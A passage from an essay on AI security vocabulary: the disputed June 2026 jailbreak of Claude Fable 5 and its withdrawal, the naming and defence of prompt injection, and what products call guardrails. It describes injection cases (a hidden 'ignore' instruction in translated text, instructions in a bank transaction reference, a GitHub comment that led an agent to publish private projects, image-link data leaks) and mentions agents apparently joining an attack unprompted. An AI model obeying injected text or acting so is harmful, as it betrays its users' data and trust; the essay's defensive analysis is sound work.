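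The person who finds a jailbreak is not always an opponent. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes researchers who discover dangerous flaws in models and have no safe, reliable way to tell the companies. It proposes a disclosure system like the one cybersecurity professionals built decades ago. That system would give the finder a recognised role, which is missing from both the prison image and the usual definition.

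A larger gap appears when nobody is attacking at all. Suppose the user of the email assistant asks it to send the accounts to Jordan, and it picks the wrong Jordan. The firm has lost confidential data, but the user asked for something reasonable and nobody tricked the model. The OpenAI agents that joined an attack on an outside company in 2026 apparently did so without any user talking them into it. Neither case is a jailbreak. A company could therefore report excellent resistance to jailbreaks for an agent that regularly sends people's files to the wrong address. (When the hostile text comes from a third party, such as a stranger who emails the user, engineers usually speak of prompt injection instead.)

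### The directive of June 2026

In June 2026 a reported jailbreak led to the withdrawal of two of the world's most capable AI models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive security work, because it was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, was available to anyone.

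Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable and found a way past some of its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did, and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

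The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived shortly after five that afternoon. It required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model, and this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by ten o'clock it had disabled both models for everyone.

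In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company understood the concern to be about a method of "jailbreaking" Fable, which it called "narrow" and "non-universal". In the demonstration it had reviewed, the model identified a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic added that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models on this standard would stop the whole industry from releasing new ones. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law.

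CNAS defines a universal jailbreak as one that gets prohibited answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. A narrow one works for a single request or a few. Anthropic uses the terms similarly, though for Fable it was mainly concerned with how many kinds of hacking a technique would unblock. "Narrow" describes breadth, not severity, so a jailbreak that produced only one devastating attack would still be narrow. In a draft severity scale that Anthropic published after the dispute, a sufficiently dangerous output can raise the rating even if the technique is narrow.

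Katie Moussouris, an outside expert whose opinion Anthropic had asked for, read Amazon's findings. She runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the findings showed the ordinary defensive work of finding bugs, fixing them and testing the fixes. "That is not a guardrail bypass," she wrote. She thought nobody could remove the model's ability to do this work without making it worse at repairing software. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, but by her account they had not read the findings.

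People familiar with Amazon's concerns later told Axios that the concerns centred on Fable's ability to write "proofs of concept", short programs which demonstrate that an attacker could exploit a flaw (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Security teams often use these to understand a bug, but an attacker could also use one as a starting point. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the model had produced one such demonstration, which the company had not mentioned on 12 June. Anthropic classes fixing simple or known flaws as harmless but developing exploits as a use it means to block, so the demonstration seems to belong to the second group. However, Anthropic reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

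### The government's reasons

Officials gave several reasons, but the formal one was the risk of foreign military use, not a jailbreak. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported, from a copy of the letter, that Lutnick feared use of the models by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, questioned whether export law reached this far. A person who sends Fable a question receives an answer and never sees the model's code or weights. The rule Lutnick cited also concerned military-intelligence uses in particular countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from everywhere.

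*US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly said a trusted partner had got past the safeguards that separated the consumer model from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix this or withdraw the model, and Amodei had declined. Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was clearly serious.

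The argument had some merit, because Anthropic had itself held Mythos-class models back as too dangerous for general release, and Fable was one of them with safeguards added. If only the safeguards made it acceptable, an official who heard that somebody had bypassed them had good reason to worry, and could not be expected to know the extent of the bypass within hours. A senior official told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026) that the company had not taken the request seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to take the model down, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

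The accounts also conflict on which abilities the bypass exposed. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had reached the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic said the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. Moussouris's reading supports Anthropic, though she described only one paper and may not have seen whatever the other companies found.

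A government official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that the government ran its own tests in addition to relying on Amazon. The official also said that Anthropic's first changes were judged insufficient by the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

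### How it ended

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon had found. It reported that the classifier stopped the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos on 26 June, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with the official's account of the first changes, unless CAISI thought them strong in general but weak on this one point.

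The new classifier blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic was already blocking many requests it believed were safe, a practice it calls a safety margin. The classifier stops anything that looks even slightly doubtful so that fewer harmful requests get through, and a weaker model answers the blocked requests. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that fixing "these so-called jailbreaks" had slowed the people who repair software, as she had predicted, while attackers could use other models. Anthropic accepted the inconvenience to ordinary users and said it would keep refining the classifier.

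### What turned on the word

The two sides were partly arguing about different things, because "jailbreak" has two senses. It can mean any way past a safeguard, or the release of whatever dangerous ability the safeguard was holding back. Amazon had found a jailbreak in the first sense, and Anthropic accepted this but disputed its importance. Moussouris used something like the second sense when she denied that the findings showed a bypass at all. Sacks seems to have assumed that the first implied the second, so that getting past Fable's safeguards meant getting Mythos.

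Someone who gets past a classifier with a safety margin may obtain only an answer that it was blocking as a precaution. The prison image makes this easy to miss, because a prisoner who is over the wall is out. Anthropic calls such a bypass a minor jailbreak and put all the reported jailbreaks of Fable in that category. In its terms, a narrow harmful jailbreak yields one kind of dangerous help, and a universal jailbreak yields a whole class of it.

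Anthropic's draft scale moves further away from the image. The score depends on how much an attacker gains over the tools already available, and scoring stops if the gain is zero. Anthropic's example is a model jailbroken to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner detects it today, so the same behaviour scores nothing. If Anthropic's comparisons with other models are right, Amazon's technique would presumably score nothing either. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but CNAS, which published its own criteria a few days before Anthropic first outlined the scale, also considered whether a jailbreak gave people anything they couldn't already get.

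The word "jailbreak" may have affected the remedy too. "Fix the jailbreak" suggests that the safeguards are sound apart from one defect. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, although many security experts say that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that no technical fix exists. Anthropic supplied a fix for one technique, which caused more mistakes elsewhere. It might have done the same if Amazon had written only that a classifier had missed some requests.

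There is better evidence that other disputes drove the decision to act. CNAS reports that in April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The US government did not cut off anyone's access to that model, although by the usual terminology this jailbreak was worse than the one reported in June. But GPT-5.5 was less capable at hacking than Mythos, and that difference probably mattered more to officials than the kind of jailbreak.

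Officials had also been considering export controls before Amazon said anything. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported, citing the White House, that the administration had threatened Anthropic with controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to the company said it had ended that access without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan relay a newspaper report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable's release. Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on AI and cybersecurity, and people on both sides described a bad working relationship. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he returned to his original ground for them, referring to the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according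 to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

If a single word frightened officials, it is at least as likely to have been "cyberweapon" as "jailbreak". Sacks said Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. Simon Willison blamed the trouble on months of warnings about the unique danger of models that could craft attacks, rather than on the term "jailbreak". He thought people without technical training had heard those warnings and now looked ready to ban any model that helped people secure their code.

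Earlier in 2026 the government had been in something like the phone owner's position. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Officials deny that this dispute had anything to do with the June order, but the government's objection changed from the developer's restrictions being too tight to their being too easy to get past. The usual definition of a jailbreak assumes that the developer decides what a model may do, which is what Anthropic and the government were fighting over.

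## Prompt injection: the comparison with database attacks

When a stranger hides instructions in an email and an AI assistant follows them, engineers call the attack prompt injection. They took the name from SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. Unlike "sandbox" and "jail", which came from outside computing, "injection" came from computer security, where engineers already understood SQL injection and knew how to prevent it.

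### SQL injection and its cure

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to most databases. Suppose a firm's staff can type a customer's name into a web page and see that customer's invoices. A programmer could write the command behind the page in either of two ways:

```
db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")
db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = ?", [name])
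```

The upper line inserts whatever the person typed into the middle of a command. If they type Smith, the database finds Smith's invoices. But if they type `Smith' OR 'a'='a`, the quotation mark after Smith ends the name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since "a" always equals "a", every invoice meets the condition, and the database returns them all. Other text could change or delete the records.

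The lower line is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a question mark in place of the name, and sends the name separately. The database treats whatever the person typed as a name, so it looks for a customer called `Smith' OR 'a'='a` and finds nobody.

The database program MySQL has supported this method since 2004, according to CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024). The two American agencies prefer it to "input sanitization", in which a program tries to clean up suspicious text, because attackers can often bypass the cleaning. They issued their alert after attackers used SQL injection against a file transfer program, affecting thousands of organisations. They blamed developers for inattention, which is fair when a developer could have written the lower line instead of the upper one.

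### How prompt injection got its name

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. In one, he instructed the model to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore those directions and write "Haha pwned!!", and the model wrote it. A longer prompt, which included a warning that the text might contain tricks, also failed.

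*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day and called SQL injection "the obvious parallel". In both cases, a developer had joined trusted instructions and untrusted text into a single string. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) brought the comparison to a wider engineering audience the same week.

Willison hoped for a similar fix, a parameterised prompt, in which developers would send the model their instructions and the outside text separately, but he said he had no idea how feasible this was. A reader then pointed out that one OpenAI model already accepted the two separately and still obeyed instructions that arrived as input. Four days after proposing the name, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but not prompt injection. He quoted glyph, a security-minded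 programmer, who thought no equivalent fix existed because the database fixes correct a mistake in syntax and a prompt has no formal syntax to correct. By April 2023 Willison considered a parameterised prompt "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the current design of language models.

The comparison therefore made two claims, one about what causes the attack and one about how to prevent it. The comparison's author doubted the second within a week, but people who had heard only the name had no way of knowing that.

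### Who attacks whom

Many people understood the name differently. In March 2024 Willison complained that he kept seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) explained that people who hear a new term seldom look it up and instead guess what it means. Those who had never heard of SQL injection guessed that prompt injection meant injecting a bad prompt into a chatbot.

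A jailbreak is a user's attack on the developer's restrictions. In the most worrying kind of prompt injection, an outsider attacks the user through the user's own assistant. Goodside's examples fit neither description exactly, because in them the user attacks the developer of the translation service. Willison still counts them as prompt injection. His test, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is whether an application has joined trusted and untrusted text.

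The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published two posts on 30 August 2023 that described different attackers. Martin R, in *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, defined prompt injection as something "a user" does to make a model misbehave. David C, in *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, imagined a bank whose assistant answers customers' questions. An attacker sends a customer a transaction request with instructions hidden in its reference. When the customer asks whether they are spending more this month, the assistant reads the instructions and sends the customer's money to the attacker.

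A team using Martin R's definition would probably check what the bank's customers typed. In David C's example, the customer types a harmless question, and the attack arrives with the bank's own records. The confusion could therefore lead a team to guard the wrong input, though no writer has shown that this has happened.

### The NCSC's argument of December 2025

Two years later David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, called the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

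He started from conversations with other security professionals. Many who knew web applications well assumed that the two kinds of injection were conceptually alike, and he could see why. Suppose a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate hides a line in it telling the model to approve the CV. The system then acts on the candidate's data as if it were an instruction. SQL injection works the same way, as do several other well-known attacks.

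A database treats commands and values as different things, so a programmer can make sure that a value never becomes a command. A language model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. David C wrote that it has no inherent distinction between data and instructions. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, label outside text as data, or try to detect attacks, but in his view all these methods try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He therefore sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever find an equivalent of the parameterised query.

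David C feared that the industry would repeat the mistake it made with SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few had protected them. Better habits followed only after a decade of breaches. Developers are now connecting language models to most kinds of software, and those who expect a complete fix for prompt injection have less reason to limit what the models can do in the meantime.

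The step from "it only predicts tokens" to "it may never be safe" is the weakest part of the argument. A model can learn distinctions that its design doesn't enforce, just as it learns grammar. When researchers quoted by Willison rewrote injected text to look less like the usual format of a privileged speaker's text, the average success rate of their attacks fell from 61 percent to 10 percent. So the models did distinguish between speakers, but partly by style, which an attacker can imitate. This supports a more modest version of David C's conclusion. Training can make a model's separation of instructions from data more reliable, but it remains a cooperative control rather than an enforced one.

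Journalists and vendors kept using the database comparison even when they reported on the NCSC. Malwarebytes wrote in *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) that the agency had once said prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", and had apparently now realised that it was worse. ThreatDown had also used the phrase in its headline *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*, but neither of the NCSC's posts of 30 August 2023 contains it. David C had already written in an NCSC post that engineers generally knew how to solve SQL injection, whereas prompt injection might be inherent in the technology.

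### The confused deputy

David C suggested that engineers think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of thinking of prompt injection as a kind of code injection. A deputy is someone who acts with another person's authority. Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), applied the word to a program in what he called a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, which sold time on its computers.

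Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The company also wanted the compiler to record which features people used, so it let the compiler write to any file in the compiler's own directory, which also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the notes. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

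Hardy asked who was to blame. The code that wrote the notes was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from both the customer and the company, and could not tell the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare could have made the compiler refuse the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files and might acquire more. The company did add a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

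Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and permits its use. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the notes. A customer who held no capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler, and typing the file's name would not give the compiler access.

In this picture, the deputy is honest, the people who make requests of it are suspect, and whoever gave it more authority than those people have is responsible. The email assistant fits this description well, because a stranger can't send mail from the firm's account but can write to the assistant, which has that access.

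The NCSC added "inherently" because Hardy's solution depends on the deputy using each authority for the right purpose. Programmers can write a compiler that always uses the customer's capability for the customer's notes. A language model reads the user's words and the stranger's words in one context before choosing its actions, so it may use the user's authority for the stranger even if the system has clearly labelled the two. David C concluded that designers can reduce the risk and the damage but can't remove the confusion. Capabilities can still limit the damage, because a confused model can misuse only the authority it has. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for agents for this reason.

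"Deputy" is also a metaphor, and it makes the model sound somewhat like a person at work, as does OpenAI's comparison of these attacks with social engineering.

### From detecting hostile text to limiting what it can do

David C treats the confusion as permanent, so he advises designers to assume that an attacker can directly use every tool the model can call, and to build the system so that the result would be acceptable. If they can't, a language model may be the wrong choice. He recommends relying mainly on safeguards that don't involve a model. He also recommends logging failed actions, since an attacker will probably need several tries. He passed on a rule of thumb from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. While the email assistant processes a stranger's message, it should be able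 to do only what the stranger could.

He warned against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can always put a request another way, and the request may not even sound hostile. Willison's 2025 talk describes a test by the security company Invariant Labs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The test used a public comment that praised a project, said it was a shame that its author was not better known, and asked for a section about the author that listed all the author's other work. An agent with access to the author's private projects wrote the section and published descriptions of those projects.

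Engineers still propose pattern-matching as a defense. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) includes a "Prompt Guard" that checks inputs before they reach the model, looking for known attack templates, disguised text and attempts to override the system prompt. The design fits the idea of injection as a foreign substance to screen out, but the paper does not rely on detection alone. It pairs the guard with limits on the agent's tools and acknowledges that the guard will sometimes block harmless text.

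David C cited two papers from 2025 for the alternative. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that untrusted input must be unable to trigger any harmful action once an agent has taken it in. The paper presents six designs, all of which make the agent less flexible.

In the strictest design, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. Hostile text in the results cannot affect it, but it also cannot use any helpful information they contain. Another design, suited to the email assistant's invoices, has a separate model read each file and answer only yes or no when asked whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is wrongly counted as an invoice. A third design deletes a customer's message once the model has turned it into a database query, so a demand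 for a large discount cannot influence the reply.

The other paper, by Edoardo Debenedetti and co-authors at Google and ETH Zurich, came slightly earlier and describes a system called CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate its approach with a user who asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to their boss. Before seeing the calendar, the assistant's model writes a short program with three steps: read today's entries, have a second model format them, and send the result to the boss's address. The second model reads the entries, some of which may come from strangers' invitations, but it has no tools. Hostile text in an entry can't add a step or change the address, but it can still alter the body of the email.

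This is very close to a parameterised query. The model fixes the program before any untrusted text arrives, and the text then fills a slot in it, as the customer's name did in the invoice search. So engineers have built something like the separation Willison wanted in 2022, but around the model instead of inside it. The likeness is imperfect because a database only compares the name with its records, while here another model reads the text and may be misled by it. David C was right about the model, but "dangerous" seems too strong for an analogy that pointed toward a design the NCSC now recommends.

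In April 2023, in the series of posts that began with the SQL comparison, Willison himself proposed splitting the work between a privileged model that never reads untrusted text and a quarantined model that reads it but has no tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues present the program-writing design as an extreme version of this idea.

None of the designs makes an email assistant completely safe. Suppose the user asks it to reply to a message from an attacker. The plan is fixed and the user chose the recipient, but that recipient is the attacker. Hidden text in the message could lead the model that drafts the reply to include confidential information, encoded in invisible characters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that even a vigilant user who checked the draft might miss it.

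### The email assistant in numbers

Suppose the operator protects the assistant with a filter that stops 99 percent of hostile messages, and 1,000 of them arrive. On average, 10 get through. If misses are independent of one another, the probability that the filter stops all 1,000 is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. With just 69 messages, it is already more likely than not that at least one gets through. A filter that stops 99.9 percent would let through one message in 1,000 on average, and the chance of at least one getting through would still be 63 percent.

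Real messages aren't independent. An attacker gains little by sending 1,000 copies of one email, because a filter will probably treat them all alike. One who learns from each failure may do better than the calculation suggests. The model may also not follow a hostile message that reaches it. If it followed one in ten, the firm would suffer one successful attack on average with the 99 percent filter.

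Willison often says that 99 percent is a failing grade in application security. He recommends removing a capability instead, usually the agent's means of sending data out. Suppose the operator's software withdraws the assistant's permission to send email as soon as a message from outside the firm enters its context. If the software works, the assistant leaks nothing by email, whether it receives 1,000 hostile messages or a million.

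With this restriction, the agent can no longer answer customers, which was part of its job. It could still write drafts for the user to send, but approval fatigue would weaken that check, and even a careful reader would miss the invisible characters. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* notes that one proposed solution would, as its author admitted, "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

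"By email" is also an important limit, because the assistant's code may still be able to send data out another way. Even displaying a picture can leak data. An attacker's text can cause a model to include an image whose web address contains the stolen information, and the user's computer sends that information to the attacker when it loads the image. Willison's talk lists 14 reports of this flaw, dated between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic.

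The restriction also has to outlast the session. If the assistant saves notes on a hostile email and reads them the next morning with its permission restored, the attack can resume. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that persists because the assistant rereads the hostile text whenever it goes through old mail.

It is much less certain how many hostile messages a firm should expect. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first for the third year running in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer reach the public record. That is plausible, but recorded incidents would also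 be few if practitioners had overrated the danger. Like the NCSC, OWASP advises assuming that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions and limiting what the model can do when they succeed.

### Did the name mislead anyone?

Practitioners say the name misled people. David C reports that colleagues misunderstood the attack, and Willison reports that strangers did. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* describes an online exchange, in which Willison took part, as a turning point in its writer's understanding of the distinction. This testimony, the middle grade of evidence, shows that the name gave some people a wrong idea. But none of these writers identifies a product that someone designed badly as a result, and none counted the engineers who heard the name and understood it.

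The two main complaints also concern audiences with opposite backgrounds. Willison's readers misunderstood prompt injection because they didn't know about SQL injection, while David C's colleagues misunderstood it because they knew SQL injection well, so a better comparison with databases would not have helped either group.

Schneier and colleagues also object that "prompt injection" suggests "a simple, singular vulnerability". They prefer "promptware", by analogy with malware, and describe attacks in seven stages, of which the injection is only the first. They advise assuming that the attacker will get in and restricting what the agent can do afterwards. Willison reached much the same advice from the comparison with databases, and David C from the comparison with Hardy's deputy. Since three different comparisons led to much the same design, it probably owes more to how language models work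 than to any of the names, though none of these writers tested this by changing only the name.

Having learned from being misunderstood, Willison chose the name "the lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. He hoped that people who couldn't guess what the three things were would look them up. McDermott suggested G0034 for much the same reason.

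## Guardrail: from roadsides to model filters

Almost everybody has seen a guardrail beside a road, whereas many people who misread "prompt injection" had never heard of the database attack it was named after. But someone who knows what a guardrail looks like may still misunderstand what it is for.

*Guardrail 101*, from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), defines a guardrail as a barrier that shields "a motorist who has left the roadway". Steering has already failed by then, and the best outcome is for the car to stop without hitting anything, so engineers prefer clearing the roadside to installing a barrier. FHWA guidance describes the flat, open strip beside a road as space for "the recovery of errant vehicles". Where engineers can't remove a hazard such as a bridge pier or a steep drop, they install a guardrail only if hitting it would do less harm than hitting the pier or going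 over the drop.

The long face of a guardrail turns a car back toward the road. In one common design for the exposed end, a car that hits head-on pushes a metal head along the rail, flattening the rail until the car stops. A car that hits the end at an angle can pass behind the rail, because the end is designed to swing aside like a gate.

Engineers test these barriers by driving vehicles into them at 100 kilometres per hour, and FHWA warns that the barriers may work less well at higher speeds. Its *Guardrail Basics* states that guardrails work for most drivers in most conditions but can't protect everyone completely. Crashes in which cars and light trucks struck guardrails killed roughly 260 people in 2013, about 0.8 percent of American road deaths, but that figure doesn't show how many people the barriers saved.

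Guardrail design assumes a driver who wants to stay on the road but makes a mistake. European road authorities call this approach the "forgiving roadside", which CEDR's *Forgiving roadsides design guide* contrasts with a roadside where trees stand too close to the traffic. The barrier mainly protects the driver who made the mistake and works without the driver's help, and the road authority is responsible for its placement. Engineers don't design it for a driver who keeps returning at different speeds to find a weak post.

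### From self-restraint to chatbots

The word *guardrail* predates the car. Dictionary.com dates it to 1825–35 and gives a railway sense, an extra rail that prevents a derailment or keeps a derailed train on the roadbed. Merriam-Webster still defines it only as a physical barrier, although all the recent example sentences on its page in May 2026 were figurative.

In American politics, "guardrail" has often meant self-restraint. In March 1993, Daniel Henninger lamented the loss of a more settled way of life in a *Wall Street Journal* editorial, "No Guardrails". Hennessey (2023), in *No Guardrails*, wrote that the paper's opinion staff still used the 1993 headline as shorthand for the decline of social norms. In *How Democracies Die* (2018), the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt named two guardrails of democracy. One was mutual toleration, where politicians accept their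 opponents as legitimate. The other was institutional forbearance, where they don't use their legal powers to the full for a temporary advantage.

Both are cooperative controls, since they work only while politicians choose to observe them. People also use "guardrails" for constitutions and laws, which courts can enforce. The National Constitution Center's *Restoring the Guardrails of Democracy* asked conservative, libertarian and progressive teams to propose reforms to strengthen such institutions. The word therefore covered steel barriers, enforceable laws and appeals to good behaviour before it became popular in AI.

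Lozada (2026), in *Guardrails Won't Deter Trump. But You Might*, called the guardrail "the most overused metaphor of Trump 2.0". He complained that it suggests some wise person inspected the road long ago and put up sensible barriers, so everyone else can sit back and watch. He also pointed out that a guardrail does little against someone determined to get past it. He was writing about a president who, in his view, tears guardrails down, but the point also applies to attackers trying to get past an AI product's safeguards.

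Software companies were using the word before ChatGPT appeared. An online dictionary page, *Definition of "guardrail"*, quotes an August 2022 announcement that invited companies to "set guardrails" on Visual Studio Live Share, a tool for writing code together. The guardrail was an enforced control that kept outsiders from joining a company's sessions. The page also quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who reported in October 2022 that some people worried about the release of open-source AI models "without guardrails".

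According to *Guardrails (AI)*, a glossary by the marketing agency Davies Meyer, the term "guardrails" became established for language models in 2023, with products such as Guardrails AI and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. In *Guardrails* (2024), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson recalled that AI guardrails were "all the rage that year", and that she expected a book she had agreed to review, also called *Guardrails*, to be at least partly about them. She described chatbot guardrails as extra context that nudges a model toward acceptable answers but cannot guarantee them. The book, by Urs Gasser and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, was about human decisions. They stressed that guardrails are not walls, because people can climb over them or even move them.

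Part of the word's appeal is that a manager can propose a guardrail without implying that anybody is up to something, which would be harder with a jail. API Evangelist, a site about the connections between programs, calls it the metaphor that "finally makes API governance palatable", meaning the rules a company sets for how its programmers build those connections. Programmers resented "gates", which suggested an office that said no. A guardrail lets them drive fast and only keeps them from going off the cliff. This complicates some engineers' view that guardrails limit an agent while its harness enables it.

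### What four products call a guardrail

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a free toolkit for controlling applications built on language models. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five kinds of "rail". The most common, according to NVIDIA, are input rails, which check the user's message before the model receives it, and output rails, which check the answer before the user sees it. Retrieval rails check documents the system has fetched, execution rails check tool calls and their results, and dialog rails steer the conversation. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, dialog rails can affect how the system prompts the model, so they may depend partly on the model's cooperation.

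Guardrails AI supplies small checks called validators, which developers combine into "guards" on a model's inputs and outputs. One example pairs a check for competitors' names with a check for rude language. "An apple a day keeps a doctor away" passes both, while a rude remark followed by news of Apple's latest iPhone fails both. *The Guardrails Hub* offers 65 validators, and several of them, including the one for competitors, are labelled "Brand risk". A guardrail of this kind protects the company that runs the chatbot from embarrassment, whereas a roadside guardrail protects the driver.

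Guardrails AI also helps developers get answers in a fixed format, such as a pet's species followed by its name. For models without built-in support for this, the software adds an instruction to the prompt describing the format. This instruction is a cooperative control meant to keep the output tidy rather than to protect anyone.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* covers the Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. It uses "guardrails" only for automatic checks on inputs, outputs and tool calls, and "human review" for a pause in which a person or a separate policy approves an action. In the sample code, a customer support agent has an input guardrail that uses a second model to check whether the user wants help with maths homework, and stops the run if so.

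Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers AI models to other companies through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists components that include filters for harmful content, forbidden topics, particular words and personal information, and checks on whether an answer agrees with its sources or follows a set of logical rules. AWS requires every guardrail to contain "at least one filter". *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode" in which the guardrail only reports what it finds instead of blocking it, so that developers can test it before relying on it.

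| Product | Input filter | Output filter | Prompt instruction | Tool permission | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Yes | Yes | Partly, through dialog rails | Partly: execution rails check tool calls and results | Not one of the five types |
| Guardrails AI | Yes | Yes | Only to set the output format | Not among its main functions | Not among its main functions |
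| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes | Separate from guardrails | Partly: tool guardrails check calls and results | Separate, as "human review" |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Yes | Yes | Not a component | Separate, as "Policy" | Not a component |

The word "guardrail" mostly refers to filters. All four products check inputs and outputs, and none includes human approval among its guardrails. The table describes what the companies supply, though, and developers may use the products in other ways.

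One exception is the tool guardrail from Pydantic, another maker of agent software, which can hold a tool call until somebody approves it. OpenAI's earlier *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) also used the word more loosely, describing an agent's written instructions as "explicit guidelines and guardrails". Its chapter on guardrails included ratings of how risky each tool was and advice on when to hand over to a person. Even there, most of the listed types were classifiers and other filters. OpenAI told developers to add "strict access controls" as well, so it evidently didn't think guardrails covered those.

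### The permission that AWS calls "Policy"

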